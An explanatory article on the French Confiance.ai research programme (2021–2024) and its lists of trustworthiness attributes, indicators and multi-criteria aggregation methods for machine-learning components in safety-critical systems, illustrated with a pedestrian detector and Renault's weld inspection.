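# Confiance.ai's trustworthiness attributes and key performance indicators for machine-learning systems

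## The programme and its first lists of attributes (2021–2022)

Confiance.ai was a French research programme that ran from January 2021 to late 2024. It studied how to engineer artificial intelligence for critical systems, such as cars, aircraft, industrial plants and other products in which an error can seriously harm people or property. Companies and regulators ask for "trustworthy" AI, but engineers cannot test for trustworthiness directly. So a group around Juliette Mattioli, of the defence and aerospace company Thales, split it into separate properties, including robustness, explainability and data quality, and looked for a number or an assessment method for each. The first results, from 2022, are mostly lists of property names with few numbers.

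The programme was the technological part of a *Grand Défi* (a French public investment scheme for new technology) on securing and certifying AI. Two other parts dealt with standards and the evaluation of applications. The launch press release, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), gives a budget of €45 million for 2021–2024, including €30 million from the state. IRT SystemX, a technological research institute at Paris-Saclay, ran the programme. The founding members were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo) and four research bodies (CEA, Inria, IRT Saint Exupéry and SystemX). Together they covered cars, aviation, energy, defence, shipping and manufacturing. The national metrology laboratory LNE had also joined by October 2021, according to a second release, *"Confiance.ai" programme* (2021).

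The partners supplied the test problems from their own products and plants. The first six included understanding road scenes from cameras, interpreting aerial photographs and helping unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. *The wall of safety for AI* (Braunschweig, Gelin and Terrier, 2022) lists what a partner had to bring: an AI feature, access to its data, the person responsible for the product, and an objection to the feature from some authority. Renault's weld inspection system, for instance, classified welds very well, but the factory's quality managers would not rely on it.

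In March 2024 the members published an engineering method and a catalogue of software tools. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) divides the catalogue into nine sets, from data management to uncertainty quantification. The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit body in Brussels, has maintained these results since its creation in September 2025 and releases them under open-source licences. Its *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) lists more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools. IRT SystemX has also started a four-year successor project on generative and hybrid AI, described in its *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026).

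### Why a learned component needs other evidence

Some cars use a camera system to detect pedestrians so that the car can brake. If programmers wrote this system by hand, a certifier could trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. With machine learning (ML), engineers give an algorithm labelled images and it adjusts millions of parameters until its outputs match the labels, so no line of code describes a pedestrian.

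Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, identify two breaks with ordinary practice. Nobody can reduce a street to a clear list of possible inputs, and nobody writes down the relation between input and output, since examples take its place. They therefore treat the training data and the model's structure and parameters as detailed requirements. This keeps the vocabulary of certification, but I would not rely on it heavily, because a set of images gives the right answer only for the images in it, and the certifier is worried about all the others.

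More testing is of limited help, because so many factors influence the model's behaviour that a valid demonstration could, in the worst case, require millions of test samples. Mathematical proof and simulation might replace some of that testing, but in 2022 both were judged to be at an early stage. The practical solution is to claim only that the system works under stated conditions, and to gather evidence only for those. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK and the Brussels association, credited this approach with significant progress for classical machine learning, but found it far harder to apply to large language models, whose range of uses nobody can fix in advance.

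Aviation offers a precedent for certifying a product by its properties, whatever technique it uses. An initiative that the US Federal Aviation Administration began in 2016 produced three "overarching properties". The intended functions must be right and complete, the implementation must carry them out under foreseeable conditions, and anything extra in the implementation must have no unacceptable effect on safety. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues consider these too abstract to use directly for certification. Lists of attributes are an attempt to specify which narrower properties would show that a product such as a pedestrian detector meets the overarching ones, and what would count as evidence for each.

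### The basic terms

*Trust* is a person's attitude, while *trustworthiness* is a property of the system. A driver who looks away from the road because the car has a pedestrian detector trusts the detector, whether or not it deserves that trust. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) follows a draft international standard in defining trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Under this definition, a detector that never misses a pedestrian is not trustworthy if its makers can show no evidence of its reliability.

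An *attribute* is a property that contributes to trustworthiness. One attribute of the detector is accuracy. Another is robustness, the ability to keep giving right answers when conditions get worse or someone tries to deceive it. A *key performance indicator* (KPI) is a number that expresses how far the system satisfies an attribute. One KPI for the detector's accuracy is the share of pedestrians it finds in a set of test images. A KPI for its robustness could be how far that share drops when engineers blur the images.

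The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the stated conditions under which the system should work. For the detector, these might be city streets by day, in dry weather, below 50 km/h. Every KPI depends on the ODD, since a buyer can't infer performance in snow from a detection rate measured on sunny streets. Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues say in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (2024) that engineers can assess the attributes only if the ODD is clear. They add that many AI prototypes have no description of one, or a vague one that amounts to "whatever the training data covered".

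### The European starting point

The programme did not begin from an empty page. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) had published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the European Commission promotes a checklist, ALTAI, to help developers apply them. Agnès Delaborde of LNE used that checklist as an example in her slides for a workshop in February 2022, Delaborde (2022), in *Can we measure trust?*. In plain words the seven are:

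- **Human agency and oversight:** people keep the power to decide, and someone supervises the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the developer protects personal data and controls how the system uses data.
- **Transparency:** people can trace and explain what the system did, and its users know what it is and what it cannot do.
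- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias, people of all abilities can use it, and those it affects have a say.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the developer considers the effects on the environment, on jobs and skills, and on democracy.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and someone manages its risks.

A car maker could agree with all of the expert group's guidance and still not know what to test. The programme also had a narrower focus than the expert group. Braunschweig and colleagues wrote that, at least in the first phases, one could read "trustworthy" as "safe", and they left dedicated work on cybersecurity to later phases. They added that the programme was still building a taxonomy from all the sources it could find, and that until it was ready they would use the terms "with their inherent ambiguities".

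### Two presentations in February 2022

Confiance.ai had a special session at SafeAI 2022, a workshop on AI safety attached to the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In *Combining Data-Driven and Knowledge-Based AI Paradigms*, Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues showed a poster with 24 attributes, sorted into five groups by the engineering discipline responsible for them.

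| Discipline | Attributes on the poster |
|---|---|
| Human-AI interaction | usability; interpretability or explainability; human-AI dialogue; ethics by design |
| Safety and cybersecurity | provability; verifiability by test; robustness; integrity or resilience |
| Software and system engineering | repeatability; performance; maintainability; auditability; monitorability |
| Data and knowledge engineering | feature characterization; data and knowledge quality; representativeness; corpus balancing and bias reduction |
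| Algorithm engineering | specifiability; traceability; correctness or validity; accuracy; complexity; transparency; vulnerability |

The grouping makes specific engineers responsible for each attribute. If the detector's training images contain hardly any children, they are not representative, and the data engineers have to fix them. If nobody can reproduce last month's test result, the software engineers have to fix the problem.

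The list is rough, though, as a set of things to measure. Feature characterization and corpus balancing (evening out the training data) are tasks, not properties of a system. Vulnerability and complexity are presumably undesirable, while most of the other entries are desirable, so a high score would be good for some attributes and bad for others. Safety, the programme's main concern, appears only in the name of a group. The list also covers the HLEG requirements unevenly. Privacy and environmental effects have no entry of their own, unless "ethics by design" covers them, and fairness appears mainly as the reduction of bias in the data. The poster announces KPIs for the attributes but does not list any.

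In her talk in the same session, Delaborde divided attributes by whether anyone knew how to score them. Accuracy could be scored with precision (the share of the detector's alarms that concern a real pedestrian), recall (the share of real pedestrians that set off an alarm) and the F-measure, which combines the two. For reliability, she named goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether observations follow an assumed statistical distribution, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond what chance would produce. She put safety, auditability and absence of bias among the attributes "not fully defined yet".

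I find the second half of that division more informative than the first. The programme was interpreting "trustworthy" as "safe" in the same month that a measurement specialist from one of its own partners listed safety among the notions that still lacked a definition. The established half is also a little less established than it looks, because Fleiss' kappa measures reliability in the statistician's sense of consistency, which differs from the failure rate an aircraft engineer would have in mind.

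For Delaborde, an attribute's definition is usable when developers can learn from it what matters and how to verify their own work, and an outside inspector can learn exactly what to check. To get there, she proposed a hierarchy with trust at the top, then a few key aspects, then attributes and sub-attributes, and at the bottom a toolbox for each. The toolbox contains scores, which are computed or observed, methods, which are the designs of experiments, and thresholds, which are the accepted values. Thresholds are easy to overlook, but someone has to decide whether a recall of 0.97, for example, is enough for a car at 50 km/h, because that can't be derived from the formula for recall.

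Delaborde also doubted that "measure" was the right verb. In metrology, the science of measurement, to measure is to compare a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, such as a length with a metre. A year later, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues wrote that nobody can measure trustworthiness in this strict sense, although each attribute can be placed on some scale. Delaborde preferred to call the process a multi-criteria assessment. Her next steps were an overall trustworthiness score, pilot tests on the programme's own use cases, and then a transfer to the international standards committee for AI.

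### Attributes along the engineering lifecycle

One of Delaborde's slides showed six stages of development, and the paper she published with Mattioli and others in September 2022 described them in detail. The stages matter for the attributes because teams often determine a property at one stage and can test it only at a later one.

The first stage is **problem specification**. The team derives requirements for the learned component from those of the whole system, and describes the ODD. It also sets figures and tolerances for performance and robustness, since the specification should cover how the model ought to respond to, for example, an adversarial attack (a small, deliberate change to the input that produces a wrong output). Each requirement on the component must become a requirement on the model, the data, or both. For example, the model may be required to detect pedestrians at 40 metres,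 and the data to include images of people with umbrellas.

In **data engineering**, the ODD becomes a specification for the data set that lists the dimensions to sample, such as lighting, weather and type of road. This stage largely determines the data's representativeness and completeness, including the coverage of rare cases. Mattioli and colleagues say there is no consensus on the dimensions of data quality. As an example, they give a 2016 classification with eight clusters: accuracy, completeness, redundancy, readability, accessibility, consistency, usefulness and trust, which here means that the information comes from an authoritative source. The team then splits the data into three independent sets for training the model, tuning it and final testing.

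During **algorithm design** the team picks a type of model, trains it and adjusts its settings until accuracy on the tuning data is acceptable. It also has to decide whether the application needs explainability. If it decides late, it may already have committed to a deep neural network, whose decisions are hard to explain afterwards.

**Implementation** means choosing the hardware, platform and programming language, which determine the response time and power consumption. The paper covers it in only a few lines because so much depends on the target computer. This is a real gap for a braking system, where a correct detection is of little use if it arrives half a second late.

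Most of the testing falls in **evaluation and verification**. Accuracy comes first and is easier to prove than robustness. A model must be accurate to be robust, but an accurate model may well be fragile, for instance because it has memorised its training images. Braunschweig and colleagues describe a simple test in which engineers add blur, dead pixels or changes of brightness to the pictures and measure how accuracy falls. This gives a curve at once, but the engineers have to go back to the product's owner to find out which disturbances are realistic and how strong they get in practice.

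Explainability is harder to assess. According to Mattioli and colleagues, asking people is still the most reliable method. Automatic measures, such as the depth of a decision tree, scale better and are more objective, but good ones are hard to define and may differ between fields. Braunschweig and colleagues had tried about a dozen explanation methods by early 2022 and found that none fully solved the problem.

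The paper's best point is that a good result on held-out data proves less than it seems to. The usual protocol checks whether the algorithm is technically sound, but it has few links to the operating constraints from the first stage and does not necessarily check whether the rare cases ended up in the training set, the test set or neither. The paper therefore recommends quality checks at every stage, with the results passed on to the next. It also concludes that, under the FAA's approach, the model may remain a black box if neither the safety assessment nor the specification requires explainability or robustness. This conclusion is in tension with any fixed list of attributes.

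The last stage is **deployment**, where the team integrates the model into the full system, monitors and maintains it, and adapts it as its surroundings change. This stage is the real test of maintainability and monitorability, two of the poster's attributes. One of the programme's aims was a component that checks whether it is within its ODD, raises an alert as it nears the boundary and stops once it is outside. For a machine to make that check, the ODD must be defined more precisely than "city streets by day".

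The September paper lists four properties to be demonstrated for the system as a whole: validity (it does everything it should and nothing else), security, explainability, and responsibility (compliance with ethical and legal rules). These do not match the five groups in the poster from seven months earlier, although Mattioli was the first author of both. The programme later regrouped its attributes again, under six macro-attributes, and began to add formulas for them.

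## The attributes and their indicators (2023–2024)

At the 2023 edition of SafeAI, Mattioli and colleagues replaced the poster's five groups with a tree, with overall trustworthiness as the root and the properties that engineers can assess individually as the leaves. The tree has four main branches. *Technology* covers properties of the system itself, such as accuracy, robustness, safety and security. *Interaction* covers usability, explainability and interpretability. *Ethics* covers lawfulness, fairness, privacy, accountability and care for the environment. *Trust intermediaries* covers third parties such as auditors and certifiers. Some properties fit more than one branch. Explainability could also belong to ethics, and the team admits that its choice was arbitrary.

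The same eight authors presented *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* at a symposium in March 2023 and published it in the journal *AI and Ethics* in January 2024. They aimed to find a KPI or an assessment method for each relevant attribute. Assessment methods are needed because several attributes still have no numerical measure.

Also in 2024, Awadid and colleagues reviewed the state of the art and grouped the attributes under six headings: data quality, operability, dependability, robustness, explainability and human control. Each is a *macro-attribute*, which engineers assess by combining the attributes below it. They assess the *atomic attributes* at the bottom of the hierarchy directly, with a metric or an "expected proof". For a pedestrian detector, the metric might be the share of pedestrians it finds in blurred images, and the proof might be a record showing that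 a driver could override the brakes. Ethics is no longer a main branch, and privacy and fairness now come under human control.

### Data quality

Engineers assess data quality mainly during data engineering. The simplest indicator is completeness:

completeness = number of items present / number of items expected

If 10,000 street images should each have a weather label and 400 lack one, completeness is 0.96. This formula is narrower than the review's definition of completeness, which is whether the data hold the information the algorithm needs. A data set in which every image is labelled can score 1 even if the algorithm needs pictures of children and there are none.

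Correctness compares a recorded value with the true one:

correctness = 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the two values

The score depends heavily on the unit of d. Suppose a label places a pedestrian 20 pixels too far left in an image 1,000 pixels wide. Correctness is 1/21, or about 0.05, if d is measured in pixels, but 1/1.02, or about 0.98, if d is measured as a fraction of the image's width. A threshold for correctness is therefore meaningful only once the team has fixed the unit.

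The 2023 paper also has a formula for timeliness, which falls as data age:

timeliness = max(1 − age / shelf life, 0)^s

Experts choose the shelf life and the exponent s, which sets how sharply the score falls. With a shelf life of four years and s = 2, one-year-old images score about 0.56. The paper prints the formula without the floor of zero, so eight-year-old images, four years past their shelf life, would get a perfect score of (−1)² = 1.

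Representativeness has no single formula, but Awadid and colleagues suggest using standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, to compare the data with the distribution in the specification. The expected proportions must therefore be written down. Suppose 20% of driving in the operational design domain is expected to happen at dusk, but only 50 of 1,000 images show dusk, not the expected 200. The chi-square statistic is then about 141, far above the critical value of 3.84 at the usual 5% significance level, so the team needs more dusk images.

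Data are diverse if they cover all the required situations. One candidate measure is Shannon entropy, which is highest when images are spread evenly over the categories. Diversity can conflict with representativeness. For example, if snow falls on 1% of days, raising the share of snowy images well above 1% makes the set more diverse but less representative.

In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues could cite only drafts of two international standards on data quality for machine learning. ISO/IEC 5259-1, on terminology, was published on 2 July 2024 (IEC, 2024). ISO/IEC 5259-2, on data quality measures, followed in November (ISO, 2024) and became a European standard in May 2025 (CEN, 2025). Developers can now start with an agreed set of measures instead of collecting formulas from separate papers.

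### Operability

Awadid and colleagues define operability as the ability to keep a system in safe and reliable working condition, according to predefined requirements. Most of their indicators for it measure only how often the model is right. Engineers compute these during evaluation and verification.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images contain a pedestrian. The detector raises an alarm for 90 of them (true positives, TP) and misses 10 (false negatives, FN). Among the 900 images without a pedestrian, it raises 30 false alarms (false positives, FP) and gives no alarm for 870 (true negatives, TN).

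| Indicator | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 0.96 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.75 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.97 |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.82 |

A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.90 on these images but a recall of zero. Braunschweig, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) call accuracy on its own a "highly misleading metric" in *AITA*, the preface to the papers from the March 2023 symposium.

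The programme's papers contain two slips here. The 2023 paper treats a precision close to 1 as showing that the model missed no true positives, but a recall close to 1 would show that. Both papers also define a false positive as a positive sample that the model misclassified, which is a false negative. A false positive is a negative sample, such as an empty street, that the model classifies as positive.

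The word "precision" is also ambiguous, because a metrologist and a data scientist could both ask for a precision of 0.95 and want different tests. In measurement science, precision means how close repeated measurements are to each other, whatever the true value. ISO uses "trueness" for closeness to the true value, and "accuracy" for trueness and precision together.

The review also lists calibration, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with how often the predictions are correct. If the detector gives each of 100 images an 80% chance of containing a pedestrian, about 80 of them should contain one. This matters for a car that brakes only when the probability of a pedestrian is above a set threshold.

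Engineers would most like to know the probability that the model will be right on future data. The review defines this as E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], where h(x) is the model's answer for an input x, c(x) is the right answer, and x comes from the distribution of future data. Because those data aren't available yet, engineers estimate E(h) by measuring accuracy on a test set. The estimate is good only if the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive.

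### Dependability

A dependable system delivers a service that people can justifiably trust. Awadid and colleagues list availability, reliability, safety, security, confidentiality, integrity and maintainability under this heading, and add repeatability and reproducibility. Only availability and reliability come with a calculation:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures (MTBF). A detector that fails five times in 1,000 scheduled hours and is down for 10 of them has an availability of 0.99 and an MTBF of 990/5 = 198 operating hours. If it instead failed 600 times for one minute each, its availability would still be 0.99, but its MTBF would drop to 1.65 hours.

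These figures come from deployment because measuring them requires hours of operation. Before deployment, a team can estimate the MTBF from the defect rate or from experience with similar systems, though the review calls this estimate "tricky" for AI software.

It is also unclear what should count as a failure. A detector that misses a pedestrian is still running, so its availability is unchanged. The review notes that some researchers measure reliability by prediction accuracy, but then accuracy appears under both operability and dependability.

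Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, suggest a way to separate the two. With a camera taking 30 images a second, a detector that is 99% accurate makes an error about every three seconds on average. They argue that a single error usually causes no accident, because safety engineers design the surrounding system so that no single fault can. Persistent errors are more dangerous because they leave time for something else to fail. An MTBF for the detector would therefore be more informative if it counted only runs of errors.

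The review defines safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, but gives no formula for it. Engineers can measure functional safety only as far as they can define the relevant properties formally.

### Robustness

The 2023 paper defines local robustness for one input at a time. A model M is locally robust at an image x if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ

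Here x′ is an altered version of the image, d measures how much it differs from the original, and δ is the largest change the team wants to allow. For the detector, δ might be a 10% change in brightness. One altered image that gets a different answer shows that the model is not robust at x. Showing that it is robust is much harder and takes a mathematical proof, because testers cannot try every possible alteration.

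A detector that always answered "no pedestrian" would pass this check perfectly, so the indicator is useful only next to recall.

Global robustness extends the requirement to all inputs in a data set, but the outputs for x and x′ need only be within some tolerance ε of each other, rather than identical. Mattioli and colleagues concede that this may be difficult or even impossible to verify, depending on the kind of output. A team could still report the share of test images at which the model is locally robust.

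Awadid and colleagues define the same two terms differently. Local robustness, or stability, means withstanding small disturbances within the operational design domain, while global robustness means coping with abnormal or unknown inputs. A detector tested only on sunny streets could satisfy the 2023 definition of global robustness and still fail in fog. A requirement for global robustness should therefore state the formula it uses.

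The tools in the review are mainly used in the evaluation stage. Some corrupt the test images or add noise, and others run adversarial attacks. One, AIMOS, checks relations that should hold between inputs and outputs, such as that a model should detect as many pedestrians in a mirror image of a street as in the original.

### Monitoring in operation

The review pairs robustness with monitoring, which continues after deployment. Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor that runs alongside the model and covers three timescales. *Present-time monitoring* checks the current input or output against fixed limits, and would reject an image that is too dark. *Near-past monitoring* checks a short window of recent data, and could detect that a pedestrian appears and disappears in successive images, even though each output looks normal by itself. *Near-future monitoring* extends a trend. If brightness falls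 steadily as a car enters a tunnel, the monitor could warn before the images become unusable.

A controller then combines the model's answer with the monitor's result to produce what Kaakai and Raffi call the "safe output". How it combines them depends on the application. On a production line, the controller might discard the model's answer after an alarm and send the part to a human inspector. The monitor must not share failure modes with the model or create new hazards.

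They tried present-time monitoring on Renault's weld inspection. To find the limits, they altered the brightness and blur of weld images and looked for the point where the model's F1 score dropped sharply. LNE, the French metrology laboratory, then tested the monitor on 11,000 randomly selected images. Recall ranged from 0.90 for vertical motion blur to 1.0 for images that were too bright. Precision was between 0.68 and 0.79, so between a fifth and a third of the alarms were false.

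LNE measured recall on images with medium or strong noise, although Kaakai and Raffi say recall matters because missing a bad weld is dangerous. A recall of 1.0 means that the monitor caught every image that was much too bright, but does not directly measure how well it detects defective welds. Precision would be lower in a factory where noisy images are rarer than in LNE's test set. The paper has no results for the near-past and near-future checks, which were still in development.

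### Explainability

Engineers can assess explainability only once they have a model. In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues treated it as a qualitative attribute with no common scale. They sorted explanation methods into three families. Visualisation methods show which parts of an input influenced the result, distillation methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, and intrinsic methods make the explanation part of the model's design.

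The 2024 review adds several formulas. The clearest is for fidelity, which applies when the explanation is itself a simple function g that imitates the model f around an input x:

F(f, g, Nₓ) = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], for x′ drawn from the neighbourhood Nₓ

This is the average squared difference between the two functions near x. Suppose the detector gives three similar images pedestrian probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and the explanation predicts 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60. The squared errors are 0.0025, 0 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.014. Lower values mean higher fidelity, and zero is perfect, so a team must reverse the scale before reporting it alongside recall or availability. The formula suits distillation methods but not heat maps laid over images, which make no predictions and so provide no g to compare with f.

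The review covers such cases with faithfulness, which tests whether the features that an explanation marks as important really matter to the model. One version removes these features and records how far the predicted probability falls. Another uses a correlation, which the review prints as −σxy/(σx + σy). The denominator should be a product:

faithfulness = −σxy / (σx × σy)

Here x can stand for the importance that the explanation assigns to each feature, and y for the model's probability without that feature. Removing an important feature should lower the probability, so a good explanation gives a negative correlation, which the minus sign turns into a positive score. Only dividing by the product of the standard deviations keeps the score between −1 and 1, the range the review states. If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the negative correlation is perfect, the covariance σxy is −0.25.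 Dividing by the product then gives a score of 1, while dividing by the sum, as printed, gives 0.25.

None of this shows whether an explanation is useful to anyone, so the review relies on asking users, for example, whether the explanation would improve their performance.

### Human control

The review gives no formula for human control. Awadid and colleagues require that people can oversee the system, that users with different backgrounds can operate it, and that it does not stop working at a dangerous moment. Teams would have to settle such requirements in the problem specification and check them again in deployment.

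The review also covers privacy, which it treats as a set of rules for the whole life of the data. Developers should remove private information when they collect data and anonymise the data when they combine them with other sources. They must also check that the cleaned data are still complete and representative. The review covers fairness in less detail. It describes a system as unfair when biases enter during training through unreliable sources or when the data change over time, but it gives no measure of unfairness for testers to compute.

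ISO/IEC 25059, the standard on quality models for AI systems, gives some help with oversight. Mattioli and colleagues cited it as a draft, and ISO (2023) published it in June 2023. ISO has since circulated a draft second edition to its members. The European enquiry on that draft closed on 12 March 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. arc42's *ISO 25059*, a reference page for software architects, already calls it a final draft. The page lists "intervenability" as a quality of AI systems, meaning whether an operator can step in before harm occurs, which a team could test by timing the intervention.

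### Comparison with the European requirements

Awadid and colleagues present their six macro-attributes as following from the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group. The match is uneven.

| HLEG requirement | Closest part of the 2024 review | What the review provides |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human control | Description, no formula |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, dependability, operability | Many formulas and testing tools; none for safety itself |
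| Privacy and data governance | Data quality; privacy under human control | Formulas for data quality, none for privacy |
| Transparency | Explainability | Formulas for explanations; traceability only in passing |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness under human control | Description, no formula |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Sustainability named only |
| Accountability | None | Named only |

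In the review, "diversity" means varied data, but the expert group uses it to mean including different people, so the shared word does not close the gap in the fifth row.

There is a good case for this focus. In weld inspection, the obvious harm is a defective part leaving the factory, and photographs of welds raise few privacy questions. Measurements also help engineers improve the system. For example, LNE's precision figures showed that the next version of the monitor had to raise fewer false alarms. In its position paper, Thales (2026) still defends systems engineering as the basis for critical AI, whether it learns from data or follows explicit rules, and counts ethics among the key considerations, along with reliability and safety.

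Other researchers define trustworthiness more broadly. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald and colleagues (2024) treat fairness, privacy and accountability as separate requirements and discuss methods for each, though their six requirements also omit societal and environmental well-being. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues object to the technical approach more generally. They reviewed work from two AI ethics conferences and found that it often concentrates on technical attributes and overlooks the social setting in which people use a system. They count fairness among those technical attributes, so adding a fairness formula to the catalogue would not resolve their objection.

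Such a formula would be easy to add. A team could compute the detector's recall separately for adults and children. If the results were 0.95 and 0.80, the gap would be 0.15. But someone still has to choose which groups to compare and, as with any threshold, how large a gap is acceptable. Mattioli accepts a version of this point in the co-written symposium preface, which calls for engineers to work with social scientists and humanities scholars to turn values into concrete standards.

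## Combining the indicators into one assessment (2023–2024)

Suppose the pedestrian detector has a recall of 0.90 and averages 198 hours between failures, and its explanations have a mean squared error of 0.014. A rival has a recall of 0.94 but averages only 120 hours between failures, and its explanations are slightly worse. The indicators alone are not enough to decide which one a car maker should buy. In their 2023 SafeAI paper, Mattioli and colleagues liken combining such figures to combining "oranges and apples", because the attributes have no common unit. Attributes can also conflict, as when making a system more effective reduces its robustness or explainability. Their importance also depends on who is judging the system, since an end user may care most about usability and a safety engineer about failures.

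The team used multi-criteria decision aiding (MCDA), a family of methods for comparing options on several, often conflicting, criteria. These methods build a numerical model of a decision-maker's preferences and apply it to the options, so the result depends on whose preferences are modelled.

### Four steps to a score

The engineers first build the tree of attributes and evaluate its leaves. Next they convert every result to a common scale, on which 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 that the system fully satisfies the criterion. Finally, they aggregate the converted values into scores for the higher-level attributes and for the system as a whole. Mattioli and colleagues write the last two steps as one formula:

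u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), ..., uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the raw results for the n attributes, such as a recall of 0.90. Each *utility function* uᵢ turns one raw result into a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1. The *aggregation function* F turns these n numbers into a single number, also between 0 and 1, and must meet three conditions:

- F(0, ..., 0) = 0, so a system that fails on everything scores 0.
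- F(1, ..., 1) = 1, so a system that satisfies everything scores 1.
- If no attribute gets worse, the overall score does not fall.

Many ways of combining the scores meet these conditions, including taking the average, the lowest score or the highest score. These methods can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

Converting the indicators to a common scale also requires judgment. An availability of 0.99 is already between 0 and 1, but for a machine that should run all year it means 3.65 days of downtime, which may be acceptable for a car wash but not for a power station. The time between failures has no upper limit, so someone has to decide how many hours would be fully satisfactory.

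### From verbal judgements to utilities

To build the utility functions, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), a method from the 1990s. According to *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004), its appeal is that people need to give only qualitative judgements about differences of value. A safety engineer would struggle to say whether a recall of 0.90 deserves a utility of 0.5 or 0.6. With MACBETH, the engineer instead compares two options at a time and rates the difference between them in one of six categories, from "very small" to "extreme".

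Suppose the team treats a recall of 0.80 as worthless and 0.99 as fully satisfactory, which fixes their utilities at 0 and 1. The engineer then judges the steps in between:

| Change in recall | Judged difference |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very large |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | medium |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | small |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | very large |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | extreme |
| 0.80 to 0.99 | extreme |

A linear program, a calculation that finds the best numbers satisfying a set of inequalities, then computes utilities for which every difference in a higher category exceeds every difference in a lower one. Utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 satisfy this condition for the four levels of recall. The differences are 0.2 for "small", 0.3 for "medium", 0.5 for both "very large" steps, and 0.8 and 1 for the "extreme" ones. On this scale, raising recall from 0.80 to 0.90 adds as much utility as raising it from 0.90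 to 0.99.

The method also detects contradictory answers. If the engineer had called the step from 0.80 to 0.90 "large" but the longer step from 0.80 to 0.95 "medium", no set of utilities would fit both answers, and the engineer would have to revise one.

Even consistent answers allow a wide range of utilities. The six judgements above would also allow a utility of 0.35 or 0.9 for a recall of 0.90, given suitable utilities for a recall of 0.95. Bana e Costa and Vansnick, who devised the method, intended its output as a basis for discussion, so a team that copies the first result into a certification file without discussing it has skipped part of the method.

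### Weighted sums and the Choquet integral

The most widely used aggregation function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each utility by a weight and adds the results. Take two detectors with these utilities for robustness and explainability:

- uneven detector: (0.9, 0.1)
- balanced detector: (0.5, 0.5)

With equal weights, both detectors score 0.5, because the uneven detector's robustness offsets its nearly useless explanations. MCDA specialists call this *compensation*, and in a safety-critical product it can hide the weakness an assessor is looking for.

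Mattioli and colleagues object to the weighted sum because it assumes that the criteria are independent, when in practice they often interact. Robustness and explainability plausibly interact. Engineers cannot find out why a robust but opaque detector still makes its few errors, and a good explanation of a fragile detector may no longer hold when the light changes. A buyer may therefore value having both properties at more than the sum of their separate values.

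The *Choquet integral*, which the team suggests as an alternative, can represent such a preference. It uses a *capacity* μ, which assigns a weight to every subset of the attributes, including each single attribute. *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe* (2019), which applies the method to composite indicators, gives two constraints: the empty set has weight 0 and the full set weight 1, and adding an attribute to a subset never lowers the subset's weight.

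For illustration, let robustness alone have a weight of 0.3, explainability alone 0.3, and both together 1. These numbers are invented for the example. The calculation starts from the lowest utility and works upwards:

- Uneven detector: both attributes reach 0.1, which counts with the weight of the pair, 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Robustness alone rises a further 0.8, which counts with its own weight, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The total is 0.34.
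- Balanced detector: both attributes reach 0.5, and neither goes further, so the total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

A detector with perfect robustness and no explainability, (1, 0), would score 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is the weight of robustness alone. An analyst can therefore find this weight by asking stakeholders how satisfied they would be with that detector, and they can answer in MACBETH's verbal categories here too. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) proves that, if analysts build both the utilities and the capacity from answers of this kind and accept a few further assumptions, the Choquet integral is the only aggregation function that fits. This is a good reason to pair it with MACBETH, as Mattioli and colleagues do.

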